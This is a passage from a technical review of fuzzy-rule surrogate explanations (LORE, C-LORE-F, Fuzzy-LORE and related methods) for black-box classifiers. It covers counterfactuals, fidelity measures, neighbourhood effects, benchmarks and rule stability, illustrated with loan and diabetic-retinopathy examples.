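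In Guided-LORE, a feature always moves by the same amount. This works well if its terms are evenly spaced, but often they aren't. C-LORE-F divides each feature into zones, with borders where two neighbouring terms cross and where a term starts or stops fitting perfectly. In an example from Maaroof and colleagues, a distance from 0 to 100 has five terms, and its zones include 15–20, 20–25 and 25–40. From 22, a step down leads to 17.5, the middle of the zone below, and a step up leads to 32.5, the middle of the zone above.

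The search therefore takes large steps where the terms are wide. If the black box changed its decision at 26 and changed back at 30, a step from 22 to 32.5 would miss both changes. A black box built from the same terms is unlikely to behave like this, but a neural network might.

C-LORE-F also limits the direction of the steps. Fixed features such as sex never change, age can only rise, and the number of years until retirement can only fall. Variable features such as weight can move both ways. For a loan applicant described by age and debt, the first round of the search produces at most three new cases: one where the applicant is older, one with more debt and one with less debt. These limits are meant to avoid explanations like "if you were 10 years younger, the decision would be different", which may be correct but are no use to the applicant.

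The limits make sense for advice, but they can distort an explanation. If both searches start from men and neither can change a person's sex, the neighbourhood contains no women, so the tree can't show that the black box treats women differently. If one search starts from a man and the other from a woman, the limits can make sex seem to affect the decision when it doesn't. All the cases with one decision are male and all those with the other are female, so a split on sex separates the decisions perfectly even if the black box ignores sex. The published description of C-LORE-F includes no safeguard against either error. It would be safer to vary every feature in the neighbourhood and apply the limits only when choosing which counterfactuals to show.

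In *A Comparative Study of Two Rule-Based Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Risk Assessment* (2022), Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues report that the search that generates the neighbours took about 50 times as long, on average, as the rest of C-LORE-F.

### Growing the fuzzy tree

C-LORE-F uses fuzzy sets to find neighbours, but its tree still has thresholds. Fuzzy-LORE replaces that tree with a fuzzy one that uses the same terms as the black box. It grows the tree with Yuan and Shaw's 1995 algorithm, a fuzzy version of ID3.

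The algorithm picks a feature and creates a branch for each of its terms. A case can belong to several branches, each to its own degree. The algorithm removes a case from a branch if its degree of membership there is below the significance level, 0.1. It then calculates a truth level for each class, the share of the branch's total membership that comes from cases in that class. If the truth level of any class exceeds 0.9, the branch ends and predicts that class. Otherwise the algorithm looks for another feature to split on.

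Suppose four applicants belong to the branch "debt is high" to degrees 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05. The black box refuses the first two and approves the others. The applicant at 0.05 drops out, so the truth level of "refuse" is (1.0 + 0.8) / (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 0.75, which is too low to end the branch. Suppose the three remaining applicants are young to degrees 1.0, 0.9 and 0.15. Taking the minimum of each applicant's two degrees, they belong to the branch "debt is high AND age is young" to degrees 1.0, 0.8 and 0.15. The truth level rises to 1.8 / 1.95 = 0.92, and the branch becomes a rule for refusal with a degree of support of 0.92.

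The algorithm chooses between features by comparing how ambiguous the classification would be after each split. With two classes, Yuan and Shaw measure a branch's ambiguity by dividing the smaller truth level by the larger and multiplying the result by ln 2. In the example, the ambiguity falls from 0.23 to 0.06. The algorithm calculates the ambiguity of every branch a feature would create and takes a weighted average.

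A branch also ends, whatever its truth level, if no feature would reduce the ambiguity further. A tree can therefore contain rules with support well below the 0.9 threshold. A reader who sees only the words of a rule can't tell whether its support is 0.95 or 0.52.

### A patient with diabetes

*Multi-Class Fuzzy-LORE* uses the example of a 65-year-old man who has had diabetes for 10 years, takes oral medication, and has an HbA1c (the measure of long-term blood sugar) of 10.5. The black box puts him in Class 1. The four risk levels are numbered from 0, so Class 1 is presumably the level that the dataset calls "mild".

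Ten years since diagnosis is "5to10" to degree 0.5 and "10to15" to degree 0.5. His HbA1c is "More9" to degree 1. The factual rule is:

IF years since diagnosis is 10to15 AND HbA1c is More9 AND treatment is oral medication THEN Class 1

The rule has a degree of support of 0.73, so its score is min(0.5, 1, 1) × 0.73, or about 0.36.

The method then looks at rules for other classes. One of them, "IF years since diagnosis is 5to10 AND treatment is diet THEN Class 0", has a support of 1 but scores 0 because the man takes medication. For each condition that holds to a degree below 0.5, the method changes the feature to the value at the centre of the required term. Here, only the treatment changes. With "diet", the rule's score rises to min(0.5, 1) × 1 = 0.5, which exceeds 0.36, so the method presents the change as a counterfactual.

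It also finds a counterfactual for Class 2. The rule requires more than 20 years since diagnosis, insulin treatment and well-controlled blood pressure, and its support is only 0.52. Changing the time since diagnosis to 22.5 years and the treatment to insulin raises its score from 0 to about 0.5.

If the man took the first counterfactual as medical advice, he would stop taking his medication while his blood sugar was very high. The rule is not a reason to do so. Doctors presumably prescribe diet alone mainly to patients with milder diabetes, so diet alone is associated with a lower risk of retinopathy in the hospital's records. A model can use this correlation to predict well even if switching to diet wouldn't protect anyone's eyes. The counterfactual also leaves HbA1c at 10.5, although it would probably rise if he stopped his medication.

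The counterfactual gives the surrogate's prediction of how the black box would classify a different record. That is valuable to a doctor checking the system. If this patient stopped his medication and someone updated his record, the system might move him to a lower risk level just as his actual risk went up.

The limits on features don't prevent this, because treatment can change in any direction. In the comparative study, C-LORE-F gives three counterfactuals for a 71-year-old on insulin. One lowers HbA1c from 7.4 to 6.5, and the other two replace insulin with diet or oral medication.

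Zhang and Wagner, in *Counterfactual linguistic rule-based explanations based on locally relevant causal mechanisms* (2025), argue that a counterfactual should change only the causes of an outcome. Their method infers these causes from data. In their example on breast masses, though, the causal graph has an arrow from BI-RADS, a radiologist's rating of how suspicious a mass looks, to the patient's age, which a rating can't affect. Zhang and Wagner warn that a graph learned from data may be inaccurate, so someone with medical knowledge still has to check it.

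### How far to change a value

The test for counterfactuals is also rather crude, because it compares the rival rule's new score with the factual rule's old score and leaves out the rest of the tree. After the switch to diet, a different rule for Class 1 might score more than 0.5, and then even the surrogate wouldn't predict Class 0.

The test can also be too strict. In the two-class example mentioned earlier, the patient's HbA1c is 9 and the factual rule "IF HbA1c is More9 THEN Class 1" scores 0.757. A rival rule for Class 0 requires an HbA1c that is "6to7" and a normal amount of albumin in the urine, which the patient already has. The rival rule scores 0.78 at an HbA1c of 6.5, so Maaroof and colleagues present 6.5 as the counterfactual value. At a higher value that is "6to7" only to degree 0.5, the rival rule would score 0.39 and fail the test. But the factual rule would no longer fire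 at all at that value, so the surrogate would already predict Class 0 unless another rule changed the result. A smaller reduction in HbA1c than the one in the explanation might therefore be enough to change the prediction.

Zhang and Wagner similarly criticise an earlier method of their own, which makes every condition of the rival rule hold perfectly. They note that this can lead to unnecessary changes and even to impossible people, such as a one-year-old who is two metres tall. As an alternative, they look for the closest real case that has a different outcome and that the model classifies correctly. Such a case can't be impossible, but it may be far from the original if the data are sparse.

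### Test results

Three measures from these experiments are most relevant here. "Hit" is the share of explained cases on which the tree and the black box agree. "Fidelity" measures their agreement on the neighbours, the same cases the tree learned from. "Counterfactual hit" measures their agreement on the changed cases the explanation proposes.

Maaroof and colleagues tested C-LORE-F on two public datasets, Adult (predicting income) and German Credit, and on the retinopathy data. The black boxes were single fuzzy trees and fuzzy random forests, which consist of many such trees. The table gives the averages over the three datasets.

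| Black box | Method | Hit | Fidelity | Counterfactual hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy random forest | LORE | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Fuzzy random forest | Guided-LORE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Fuzzy random forest | C-LORE-F | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Fuzzy tree | LORE | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Fuzzy tree | Guided-LORE | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Fuzzy tree | C-LORE-F | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

The surrogates reproduce the decision almost perfectly but are much worse at predicting what would change it. Even in C-LORE-F's better result, its tree and the black box disagree on about four in ten counterfactual cases. With a fuzzy tree as the black box, C-LORE-F has the lowest counterfactual hit of the three methods. The standard deviations are around 0.4, so the quality of the counterfactuals varies greatly from case to case.

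A surrogate can have high fidelity and still give poor counterfactuals. A slightly misplaced threshold doesn't affect most neighbours, because they lie some way from the boundary. But LORE's counterfactual cases lie just beyond the threshold, so a small error can put them on the wrong side of the black box's boundary. The problem also occurs with non-fuzzy black boxes. The LORE paper reports a counterfactual hit of 0.59 across random forests, neural networks and support vector machines.

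On the retinopathy data alone, Maaroof and colleagues report a counterfactual hit of 0.79 for LORE, 0.83 for Guided-LORE, 0.89 for C-LORE-F and 0.96 for Fuzzy-LORE. These figures are far higher than 0.58, but they exclude the two public datasets, on which the methods did worse. An expert defined the fuzzy sets for the retinopathy data, whereas an algorithm produced those for the other two. Maaroof and colleagues think that both the expert's definitions and the black box's higher accuracy on the retinopathy data helped. Three datasets are too few to separate the two effects.

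Fuzzy-LORE and C-LORE-F find their neighbours in the same way, and their hit and fidelity are nearly identical. The improvement from 0.89 to 0.96 must therefore come from the fuzzy tree or from the new way of constructing counterfactual cases. Moving a value to the centre of a term, rather than just past a threshold, makes the case more likely to cross the black box's boundary even if the tree has misplaced that boundary. However, Fuzzy-LORE's counterfactual cases were on average closer to the patient than C-LORE-F's, so larger changes are unlikely to be the whole reason. Giving both trees the same procedure for constructing cases would show whether the fuzzy tree or the procedure is responsible.

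*Multi-Class Fuzzy-LORE* also scores higher than LORE and C-LORE-F on counterfactual hit, this time with all four risk levels, while C-LORE-F scores slightly higher on fidelity. The scores are not fully comparable because LORE and C-LORE-F handle only two classes. Each had to explain four separate "this level or not" problems, and its scores are averages over the four.

Nearly all the counterfactual cases from the multi-class method changed the black box's decision. They left more than 80% of the features unchanged, which for nine features means fewer than two changes on average. However, the cases for one patient tend to be very similar, so the eleven in the paper's example don't amount to eleven distinct options. Because the risk levels have an order, the method can also restrict the neighbourhood to the patient's level and the levels next to it, which improved the counterfactual hit further.

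C-LORE-F and its successors were tested only on black boxes that were themselves fuzzy classifiers. The methods are model-agnostic in principle, but the surrogate also received the black box's own terms and fuzzy sets, which indicate roughly where its decisions are likely to change. A neural network has no such terms, so someone would have to choose them. The counterfactual hit of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence of how well Fuzzy-LORE would work on other models.

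Ordinary decision trees are still used to explain neural networks. *ReasonX* (2026) can use one as a global or local surrogate, and its documentation includes an example in which a tree with at most three levels imitates a neural network. ReasonX derives contrastive rules, which show what would lead to a different decision, and queries the black box to measure their fidelity. Testing Fuzzy-LORE on the same neural networks would show whether fuzzy terms improve counterfactuals when the black box doesn't use fuzzy terms itself.

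### One factual rule or several

An ordinary tree sends each case down exactly one branch, so LORE has only one factual rule to show. In a fuzzy tree, several branches usually fire for the same case. Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, in *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees*, show only the strongest branch. They explain the trees themselves rather than using them as surrogates, but anyone using a fuzzy tree as a surrogate must also decide which branches to show.

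One of their examples is a beer with a colour value of 28 and an alcohol content of 8.9%. The rule "IF colour is brown AND strength is high THEN Belgian Strong Ale" fires to degree 0.6, and the same rule with "very high" fires to degree 0.4. The explanation includes only "high", so it gives the correct class but doesn't show that the beer's strength is close to "very high".

Putting an ordinary tree into words can cause a worse error. For the same beer, an ordinary tree has the condition that colour is at least 25. Stepin and colleagues replace this with the term whose range overlaps most with the range from 25 to 45, as a fraction of the total range the two cover. "Black" runs from 29 to 45 and scores 16/20 = 0.8, while "brown" runs from 19 to 29 and scores 4/26 = 0.15. The explanation therefore calls the beer black, although the experts define a beer with a colour value of 28 as brown.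 A fuzzy tree avoids this because it uses the experts' terms from the start.

In tests on 400 beers, the fuzzy trees produced shorter factual rules than the ordinary trees but longer counterfactuals. Their factual rules had 2.1 conditions on average, compared with 2.3 to 2.6 for the ordinary trees. Their counterfactuals also had 2.1, compared with 1.3 to 1.9.

In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations in Fuzzy Classification Trees*, Fernandez, Aledo and colleagues (2022) allow a factual explanation to contain several rules. The documentation of their software, xai-teacher's *teacher.explanation*, describes several ways to choose them. One adds rules until their combined support exceeds an average, and another adds rules as long as they are similar enough in strength. A third adds only enough rules to make the explanation "robust", which presumably means that those rules would secure the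 decision by themselves.

In the loan example, the strongest rule supported the outcome that lost when all the rules were combined. Even when the strongest rule supports the winning outcome, it may not be enough to explain the decision. Suppose two rules for refusal have strengths of 0.40 and 0.30, and two for approval have 0.35 and 0.10. Refusal wins by 0.70 to 0.45, but the strongest refusal rule alone would not outweigh the two approval rules together. The explanation therefore has to include both rules for refusal.

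In Fuzzy-LORE, the strongest rule determines the surrogate's decision, but Maaroof and colleagues show up to three rules because they consider one uninformative. A better reason is that one rule can mislead people about what would change the decision. Suppose one rule puts a patient at high risk because of HbA1c, and a slightly weaker one does so because of albumin in the urine. A patient who sees only the HbA1c rule might expect a lower HbA1c to change the result, but the albumin rule would still fire. But showing more rules makes the explanation longer. At about two conditions per rule, as in the beer trees, three rules would give the patient about six conditions to read, along with any counterfactuals.

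## How faithfully do fuzzy rules reproduce a black box?

A surrogate's measured fidelity depends on the test cases. Tests of LORE and its successors used the explained cases, which gave the "hit" score, and their neighbours. Tests can also use held-out data, meaning real cases not used to fit the surrogate.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 35% of income, and a surrogate has learned a limit of 42%. The two models disagree only when repayments are between 35% and 42% of income. If the applicant whose decision is being explained has repayments of 40%, the bank's model refuses them and the surrogate accepts them, so fidelity on the explained case is 0. If the made-up neighbours have repayments spread evenly from 5% to 75%, the models disagree on 7 of those 70 percentage points, and fidelity on the neighbourhood is 0.90. If the bank's real applicants have repayments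 spread evenly from 30% to 50%, the models disagree on 7 of 20 points, and fidelity on held-out data is 0.65. Someone who saw only the 0.90 would trust an explanation that gets this applicant's decision wrong.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how much a surrogate's average error over a neighbourhood can understate its error on the nearest cases. The black box was a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger explained 50 points close to its decision boundary with logistic surrogates, which are linear models that output a probability, and tested each surrogate on 4,500 new cases. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over all cases but 0.109 over the nearest ones, or typical errors of about 23 and 33 percentage points. The nearest region contained only 4.3% of the cases,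 so its larger errors barely affected the average. These surrogates weren't fuzzy, but an average can hide local errors in the same way for any surrogate.

A surrogate's fidelity score also depends on the measure. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives an R² of 0.75 if those outputs have a variance of 0.04, but only 0.2 if the variance is 0.0125, so the same error scores worse where the black box's outputs vary little. Agreement on classes can overstate a surrogate's fidelity. If the bank's model refuses 95% of a neighbourhood, a surrogate that always predicts refusal scores 0.95 without using the features.

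A surrogate with high fidelity may also fail to capture what makes the black box worth using. Suppose a network is right about 90% of borrowers and a surrogate agrees with it on 95%. If the network is right in every case where they disagree, the surrogate is right about only 85%, and a simple model trained directly on the borrowers' records might do better. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found several regression tasks where surrogates with high fidelity predicted worse than linear models trained on the data.

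### How the neighbourhood changes the explanation

Suppose the bank's model refuses nearly everyone with high debts, but refuses people with low debts only if they are under 25. For a 24-year-old with low debts, a surrogate trained on a wide neighbourhood will mostly learn that high debts lead to refusal, which doesn't explain why this applicant was refused. A surrogate trained on a narrow neighbourhood can learn that age was the reason.

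According to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018), LIME tends to hide local influences in this way. Descriptions of LIME differ on the centre of the bell curve from which it draws its cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues put it at the explained case, but Laugel and colleagues, who ran the LIME software with its default settings, put it at the average of the dataset. In that version, only the distance weights make the surrogate local. When Laugel and colleagues explained three widely separated points on the crescents, LIME drew boundaries with similar slopes, although the black box's boundary ran in different directions near each point.

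Laugel and colleagues measure the problem by filling a small sphere around the explained case with evenly spread new cases and calculating the surrogate's AUC there. AUC is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compare LIME with their own method, Local Surrogate, which searches in growing spheres for the closest case with a different decision, then draws its training cases around that point.

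| Dataset | LIME | LIME with narrower weights | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrower weights helped on the crescents but hardly at all on the real data, where moving the sample to the boundary raised AUC by 0.10 to 0.18. AUC suits a method that concentrates on boundaries, because it can be computed only for spheres that contain both decisions. Still, a surrogate needs cases from both sides of a boundary to learn where it lies, and LORE's search also provides them.

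The size of the neighbourhood can even reverse an explanation. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted surrogates within different radii of a single case on the crescents. One feature's coefficient was positive with the largest radius and negative with smaller ones. Neither sign was wrong, because each surrogate described the average trend in its own region, but a reader who saw only one surrogate would be misled about the other region.

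Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, meaning the size of the region the surrogate describes. In their example, a decision tree with seven leaves matches the black box on 92% of the whole input space. In a smaller region, a tree of that size could be more faithful, or a smaller tree equally faithful. In a tiny region, a surrogate can be simple and almost perfectly faithful, but it is nearly useless because it applies to hardly anyone else. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates at many radii and showing the user how the results change. With fuzzy rules, a user could see the radius at which "age is young" drops out of the explanation.

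The way samples are drawn matters, as does their distance from the case being explained. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the Adult dataset, once with LIME's own sampling and once with samples from the 150 nearest real records. The squared error on nearby held-out people was 0.017 with LIME's sampling and 0.006 with the nearest records, and the most important feature differed in 90% of the explanations. The two procedures differ in several ways, so Burger doesn't attribute the result to any single difference.

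A more controlled test shuffled feature values among the real neighbours, which broke up their usual combinations. The error stayed between 0.006 and 0.007, but the most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of the explanations. Even drawing a second sample the same way as the first changed that feature in 8%.

### Fuzzy rules compared with other explainers

The broadest test of fuzzy surrogates on non-fuzzy black boxes is probably Tekin's benchmark from June 2026. It uses 13 datasets, 12 for classification and one for regression, with between 178 and about 49,000 cases each, on subjects such as credit, heart disease, spam and reoffending. The black boxes are random forests, gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost), neural networks and support vector machines. The benchmark compares fuzzy rules with an ordinary decision tree with thresholds, LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which looks for a rule that matches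 the black box's prediction in at least 95% of the cases the rule covers.

Tekin's fuzzy method keeps at most seven features, gives each three terms and considers every combination of terms, for up to 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules. Each rule takes the class that the black box assigns to most of its members, weighted by membership, and the method discards rules with too few members or too little agreement. Tekin measures fidelity on the third of the data held out from fitting. The table also includes three tests from outside the 13 datasets.

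| Test | Measure | Fuzzy rules | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 classification datasets | Agreement | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| Iris (three species of flower) | Agreement | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Artificial feature interaction | Agreement | 0.736 | 0.839 |
| California Housing (house prices) | R² | 0.422 | 0.840 |

On the 12 classification datasets, fuzzy rules and trees do not differ significantly in fidelity (p = 0.73). Because a non-significant difference doesn't show that they are equally faithful, Tekin also ran an equivalence test, which supports a difference of less than five percentage points (p = 0.002). That margin is generous, since the tree disagrees with the black box on 10% of cases and a surrogate that disagreed on almost 15% would still count as equivalent.

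Tekin tuned the tree's depth but left the fuzzy rules at their default settings, which favoured the tree. After tuning, the fuzzy rules reached 0.904 on five datasets, compared with 0.893 for the tree. However, the paper describes the two methods as having equal tuning budgets in one passage and the tree as untuned in another, so these results aren't good evidence that the fuzzy rules are better.

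Tekin also re-implemented four other fuzzy methods, which scored between 0.668 and 0.886 on random forests, against 0.902 for Tekin's own rules and 0.920 for the tree. Tekin warns that the re-implementations may contain errors, and the lowest-scoring one did suspiciously badly on one dataset. Even so, the fuzzy methods differ from one another far more than the best of them differs from the tree. The method used to learn the rules seems to affect fidelity more than whether their conditions have gradual edges.

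Anchors agreed with the black box on 96.3% of the cases its rules covered, but those rules covered only 22.8% of cases on average, whereas the fuzzy rules covered nearly all of them. Tekin multiplies the two figures for Anchors to get 0.220, which treats every uncovered case as an error. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants a description of the whole model, but an applicant who wants to know why one application was refused loses little if the rule doesn't apply to most other people. LIME and SHAP produce weights instead of decisions, so Tekin has to convert the weights into predictions and doesn't claim that the resulting scores show that either method is inferior.

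The fuzzy surrogate reaches its fidelity with an average of 176 rules, compared with 17 leaves for the tree. About 27 rules fire for a typical case. In the loan example, the strongest rule was on the losing side of the vote, but this seems to be rare. When Tekin used only the strongest rule for each case, fidelity was 0.892, or 99% of the full rule base's score. A selection of rules that covered 95% of cases, typically four rules, reached 0.873.

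### House prices and feature interactions

Tekin attributes the poor result on California Housing mainly to the form of the rules. Each rule predicts a fixed price, and each feature has only three terms, so the surrogate can't match prices that vary continuously. The three-term grid is the more likely cause, because an ordinary tree also predicts a fixed price in each leaf, yet it scored twice as high. A tree can split the same feature repeatedly where prices change fastest, whereas the fuzzy method is limited to three terms. The fuzzy method also adjusts its terms to the black box only in classification, not in regression. On the benchmark's own regression dataset, which concerns the progression of diabetes, the fuzzy rules scored 0.741, only about three points below the tree.

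In the artificial interaction, a pattern known as XOR, a case belongs to class 1 if two features, x₁ and x₂, have the same sign, and to class 0 otherwise. Tekin's method places the terms by looking for changes in the black box's prediction along one feature at a time. There is no change to find along x₁ alone, because half of the cases at every value belong to each class. However, an older fuzzy method without this step did no better, at 0.752, so the step can't be the whole explanation.

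Nor is the pattern beyond fuzzy rules in general. Suppose each feature has the terms "low" and "high", which cross at zero, and that x₁ is high to degree a and x₂ to degree b. Two rules predict class 1, for "both high" and "both low", and two rules predict class 0. With the product, the total support for each class is

class 1: ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

class 0: a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

The difference is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), which is positive exactly when the features have the same sign. So four rules reproduce the pattern perfectly.

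The problem must lie in how the method learns its rules. It ranks features by how informative each one is on its own, so it may discard the two that matter if there are many others. The third term, "medium", could also cause errors. If it is centred on zero, the cases that fit "x₁ is medium AND x₂ is high" are split evenly between the classes, so the rule's class is close to arbitrary.

Tekin's surrogates are all global, so these results don't show how well a local fuzzy surrogate would imitate the same black boxes. A local surrogate has less to imitate. For example, in a small neighbourhood around a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.1, x₁ is always positive, so only the sign of x₂ matters. The interaction appears only close to the point where both features are zero. But errors near a decision boundary, which hardly affect a global average, can dominate the neighbourhood of a case near one. So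 0.889 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for local surrogates. A local surrogate still needs enough terms to change slope where the black box does.

### Disagreement among rules

When several fuzzy rules fire for the same case, their disagreement may indicate that the black box is unsure. Tekin measures it with rule entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the total firing strength that comes from rules for class c. In the loan example, with strengths calculated by the product, the rules for refusal had 45% of the total and those for approval 55%. The entropy is therefore 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two classes. A split of 90% to 10% would give 0.47 bits, and it would be 0 if all the firing strength came from rules for one class.

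Across the 12 classification datasets, rule entropy had a mean rank correlation of 0.42 with the entropy of the black box's probabilities. Cases where the black box was less certain tended to have higher rule entropy, but with many exceptions. The correlation was significant on 11 datasets and practically zero on the other, Ionosphere, which has 34 features and only 351 cases.

Some of the exceptions occur because fuzzy sets have gradual boundaries. If the bank's model has a fixed cut-off at age 34, it may classify a 36-year-old with complete certainty, yet the rules for "young" and "adult" will both fire and predict different outcomes.

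Tekin also tested whether rule entropy can reveal the black box's mistakes. It had an AUC of 0.586, only a little better than chance, while the black box's own probabilities reached 0.766. Flagging the cases with above-median entropy in each dataset caught 73% of the errors, compared with about 50% expected from flagging a random half. The black box's probabilities are the better guide to errors when they are available, but with rule entropy one can look up which rules disagree.

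Tekin considers this signal unavailable from an ordinary tree, because each case follows a single branch. A tree does lack disagreement among rules, but a leaf usually contains training cases from several classes, and the entropy of that mixture also measures uncertainty. Comparing leaf entropy with rule disagreement would show whether fuzzy rules have an advantage here.

### Rules built from a network's attributions

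Aghaeipoor and colleagues get better results on an XOR pattern in *Fuzzy Rule Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*. They train a neural network, then score how much each feature contributed to each prediction (its attribution). For every training case, they build rules with one, two and three conditions from the highest-scoring features, using the terms that fit the case best. They remove a longer rule if a shorter one makes the same prediction with at least as much confidence, and keep the most confident rules for each class.

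Only two of the ten features in their XOR data mattered. In the best version, the rules matched the network on 93% of cases, and an example rule base had only five rules. A network that has learned the interaction will give high scores to both relevant features, even though neither is informative alone. The data differ from Tekin's, so the 93% and the 0.736 aren't directly comparable.

Over six datasets, Aghaeipoor and colleagues found no significant difference in fidelity between their fuzzy rules and those of ECLAIRE, a method that extracts rules with thresholds from a network's layers, but a test on so few datasets could easily miss a real difference. Most versions of their method produced significantly fewer rules than ECLAIRE. On a breast cancer dataset with 1,000 measurements of gene activity, their rule bases used about 10 of the measurements, in around 30 rules with two conditions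 each. On a particle physics dataset, they used 18 of 50 features.

High fidelity can be misleading when some classes are rare, as in another breast cancer dataset. The two versions with the highest fidelity on this dataset averaged only 2 and 2.5 rules. Aghaeipoor and colleagues consider these fidelity scores unreliable because the low AUC suggests that so few rules don't cover all the classes.

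Another problem with the fidelity figures is that the published algorithm appears to take each rule's class from the training data, not from the network's predictions. The XOR results are consistent with this, since the rules matched the true classes more often (96.5%) than they matched the network's predictions (93%). If the algorithm does work this way, the rules are less a surrogate than a second classifier with features selected using the network, and the two models agree mainly because both are usually right. Such rules may not reproduce the network's mistakes.

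The method is also not model-agnostic. It gets its attributions from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or gradient SHAP, which all work backwards through the network's layers and so need access to its weights. They can't explain a model that a bank makes available only through queries, or a random forest, which has no gradients. LIME or KernelSHAP could supply attributions from queries alone. Aghaeipoor and colleagues found that the choice among their three attribution methods made little difference, but they didn't test any that need only queries.

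### Tests of local fuzzy surrogates

There is little direct evidence on local fuzzy surrogates for non-fuzzy black boxes. The fuzzy methods in the LORE family explained fuzzy classifiers, and according to Tekin, Zhu and colleagues compared their surrogate only with LIME, on three datasets.

In *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime*, Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis (2026) explain a neural network with a fuzzy tree fitted to real neighbours, as in their work on the frigate's gas turbine. To check the explanations, they generated data in which exactly three features determined the outcome, and the features in the tree matched the true ones with an average agreement above 90%. The tree therefore usually finds the right features, but this test doesn't measure fidelity, because a rule that requires a feature to be "low" when the network responds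 to high values would score just as well. The network's final layer also uses fuzzy membership functions, so it isn't an entirely non-fuzzy black box.

Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, use local TSK rules to explain controllers, which are models that choose a machine's next action from its current state. They also require what they call behavioural fidelity, which means that the machine should move in the same way if the surrogate took over from the controller. Ordinary fidelity doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the surrogate for a pole-balancing controller pushes slightly too weakly each time, the pole may gradually lean into positions outside the neighbourhood, where the surrogate is even less accurate.

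Yin and colleagues therefore train the surrogate in three steps. It learns from the neighbourhood for about 2,000 rounds, then from a mixture of local cases and cases from the controller's whole range for about 500. In the last 50 or so rounds, they also compare how the machine moves under the surrogate and under the original controller. This step requires equations for the machine's motion in addition to queries to the controller. The extra goals may also make the surrogate somewhat less accurate near the explained case. Yin and colleagues tested the framework on a balancing pole and on a robot that avoids obstacles, and compared it with LIME and SHAP on the robot.

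### Would the same data give the same rules?

A faithful surrogate may still give a different explanation each time someone fits it. Tekin reports a stability of 0.986 for fuzzy rules and 0.994 for trees, but this is the share of predictions that stay the same when the inputs change very slightly. It doesn't measure whether the rules would stay the same after refitting.

Mencar and Castiello, in *Descriptive Stability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, propose a measure of descriptive stability. They fit a fuzzy classifier several times to slightly different parts of a dataset and compare every pair of results on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the score reflects the vocabulary, meaning whether the two classifiers use the same features and terms and how much fuzzy sets with the same name overlap. For the other half, they pair each rule in the smaller rule base with a counterpart in the larger one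 to maximize total similarity, then divide that total by the number of rules in the larger one.

The experiments covered fuzzy decision trees, a simplified version of those trees, and FURIA, a rule learner designed for accuracy. Each method produced ten classifiers per dataset, and any two of the ten shared about 89% of their training data.

| Dataset | Fuzzy tree | Simplified fuzzy tree | FURIA |
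|---|---|---|---|
| Beer styles | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.760 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.832 | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| Wine | 0.873 | 0.694 | 0.692 |

Simplifying the trees made them less stable on all three datasets. Mencar and Castiello suggest that any single change has a larger effect on a small rule base. A user who asks for a shorter explanation may therefore get one that depends more on chance.

The two least similar fuzzy trees for beer have a similarity score of 0.736. One has 29 rules and the other 24, and they divide bitterness into different terms. Both use the term "high", but it peaks at a bitterness of about 102 in one tree and 146 in the other. A beer with a bitterness of 102 is therefore fully "high" in one tree and "high" only to degree 0.19 in the other.

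These classifiers learned from real data, not from a black box's outputs, but the measure would also work for surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* does something similar for local surrogates by generating several neighbourhoods for the same case and comparing the resulting explanations. In a local fuzzy surrogate, a new neighbourhood can change the rules. It can also change what the words in the rules mean, unless the terms are fixed in advance.

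## How finely should the linguistic terms divide a feature?

Fixing the terms in advance keeps them the same across explanations, but someone has to decide how many terms each feature gets. If a bank describes income only as "low" or "high", applicants with very different incomes can get the same label. Ten terms allow more exact rules, but readers have to learn ten ranges, and the number of possible rules grows quickly.

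The number of terms is only one of the choices that determine a rule base's granularity, or how finely its rules divide up the possible cases. A rule that names one term for every feature covers one cell of a grid. With K terms for each of n features, the grid has Kⁿ cells, so seven features allow 2,187 such rules with three terms each and 78,125 with five.

Rules can also leave features out. In the grid with three terms per feature, "IF age is young AND debt is high" omits the other five features, so it covers 3⁵ = 243 cells. A rule base can therefore divide each feature finely and still consist of broad rules.

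A condition can also join terms, as in "debt is low or medium". Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, show that the simpler "at most medium" can replace "small or medium" if the terms form a strong fuzzy partition. They calculate "or" by adding the two degrees, up to a maximum of 1, so a debt halfway between the peaks of "low" and "medium" fits "low or medium" perfectly. If "or" takes the higher degree instead, the fit at that point drops to 0.5, and "low or medium" no longer means the same as "at most medium".

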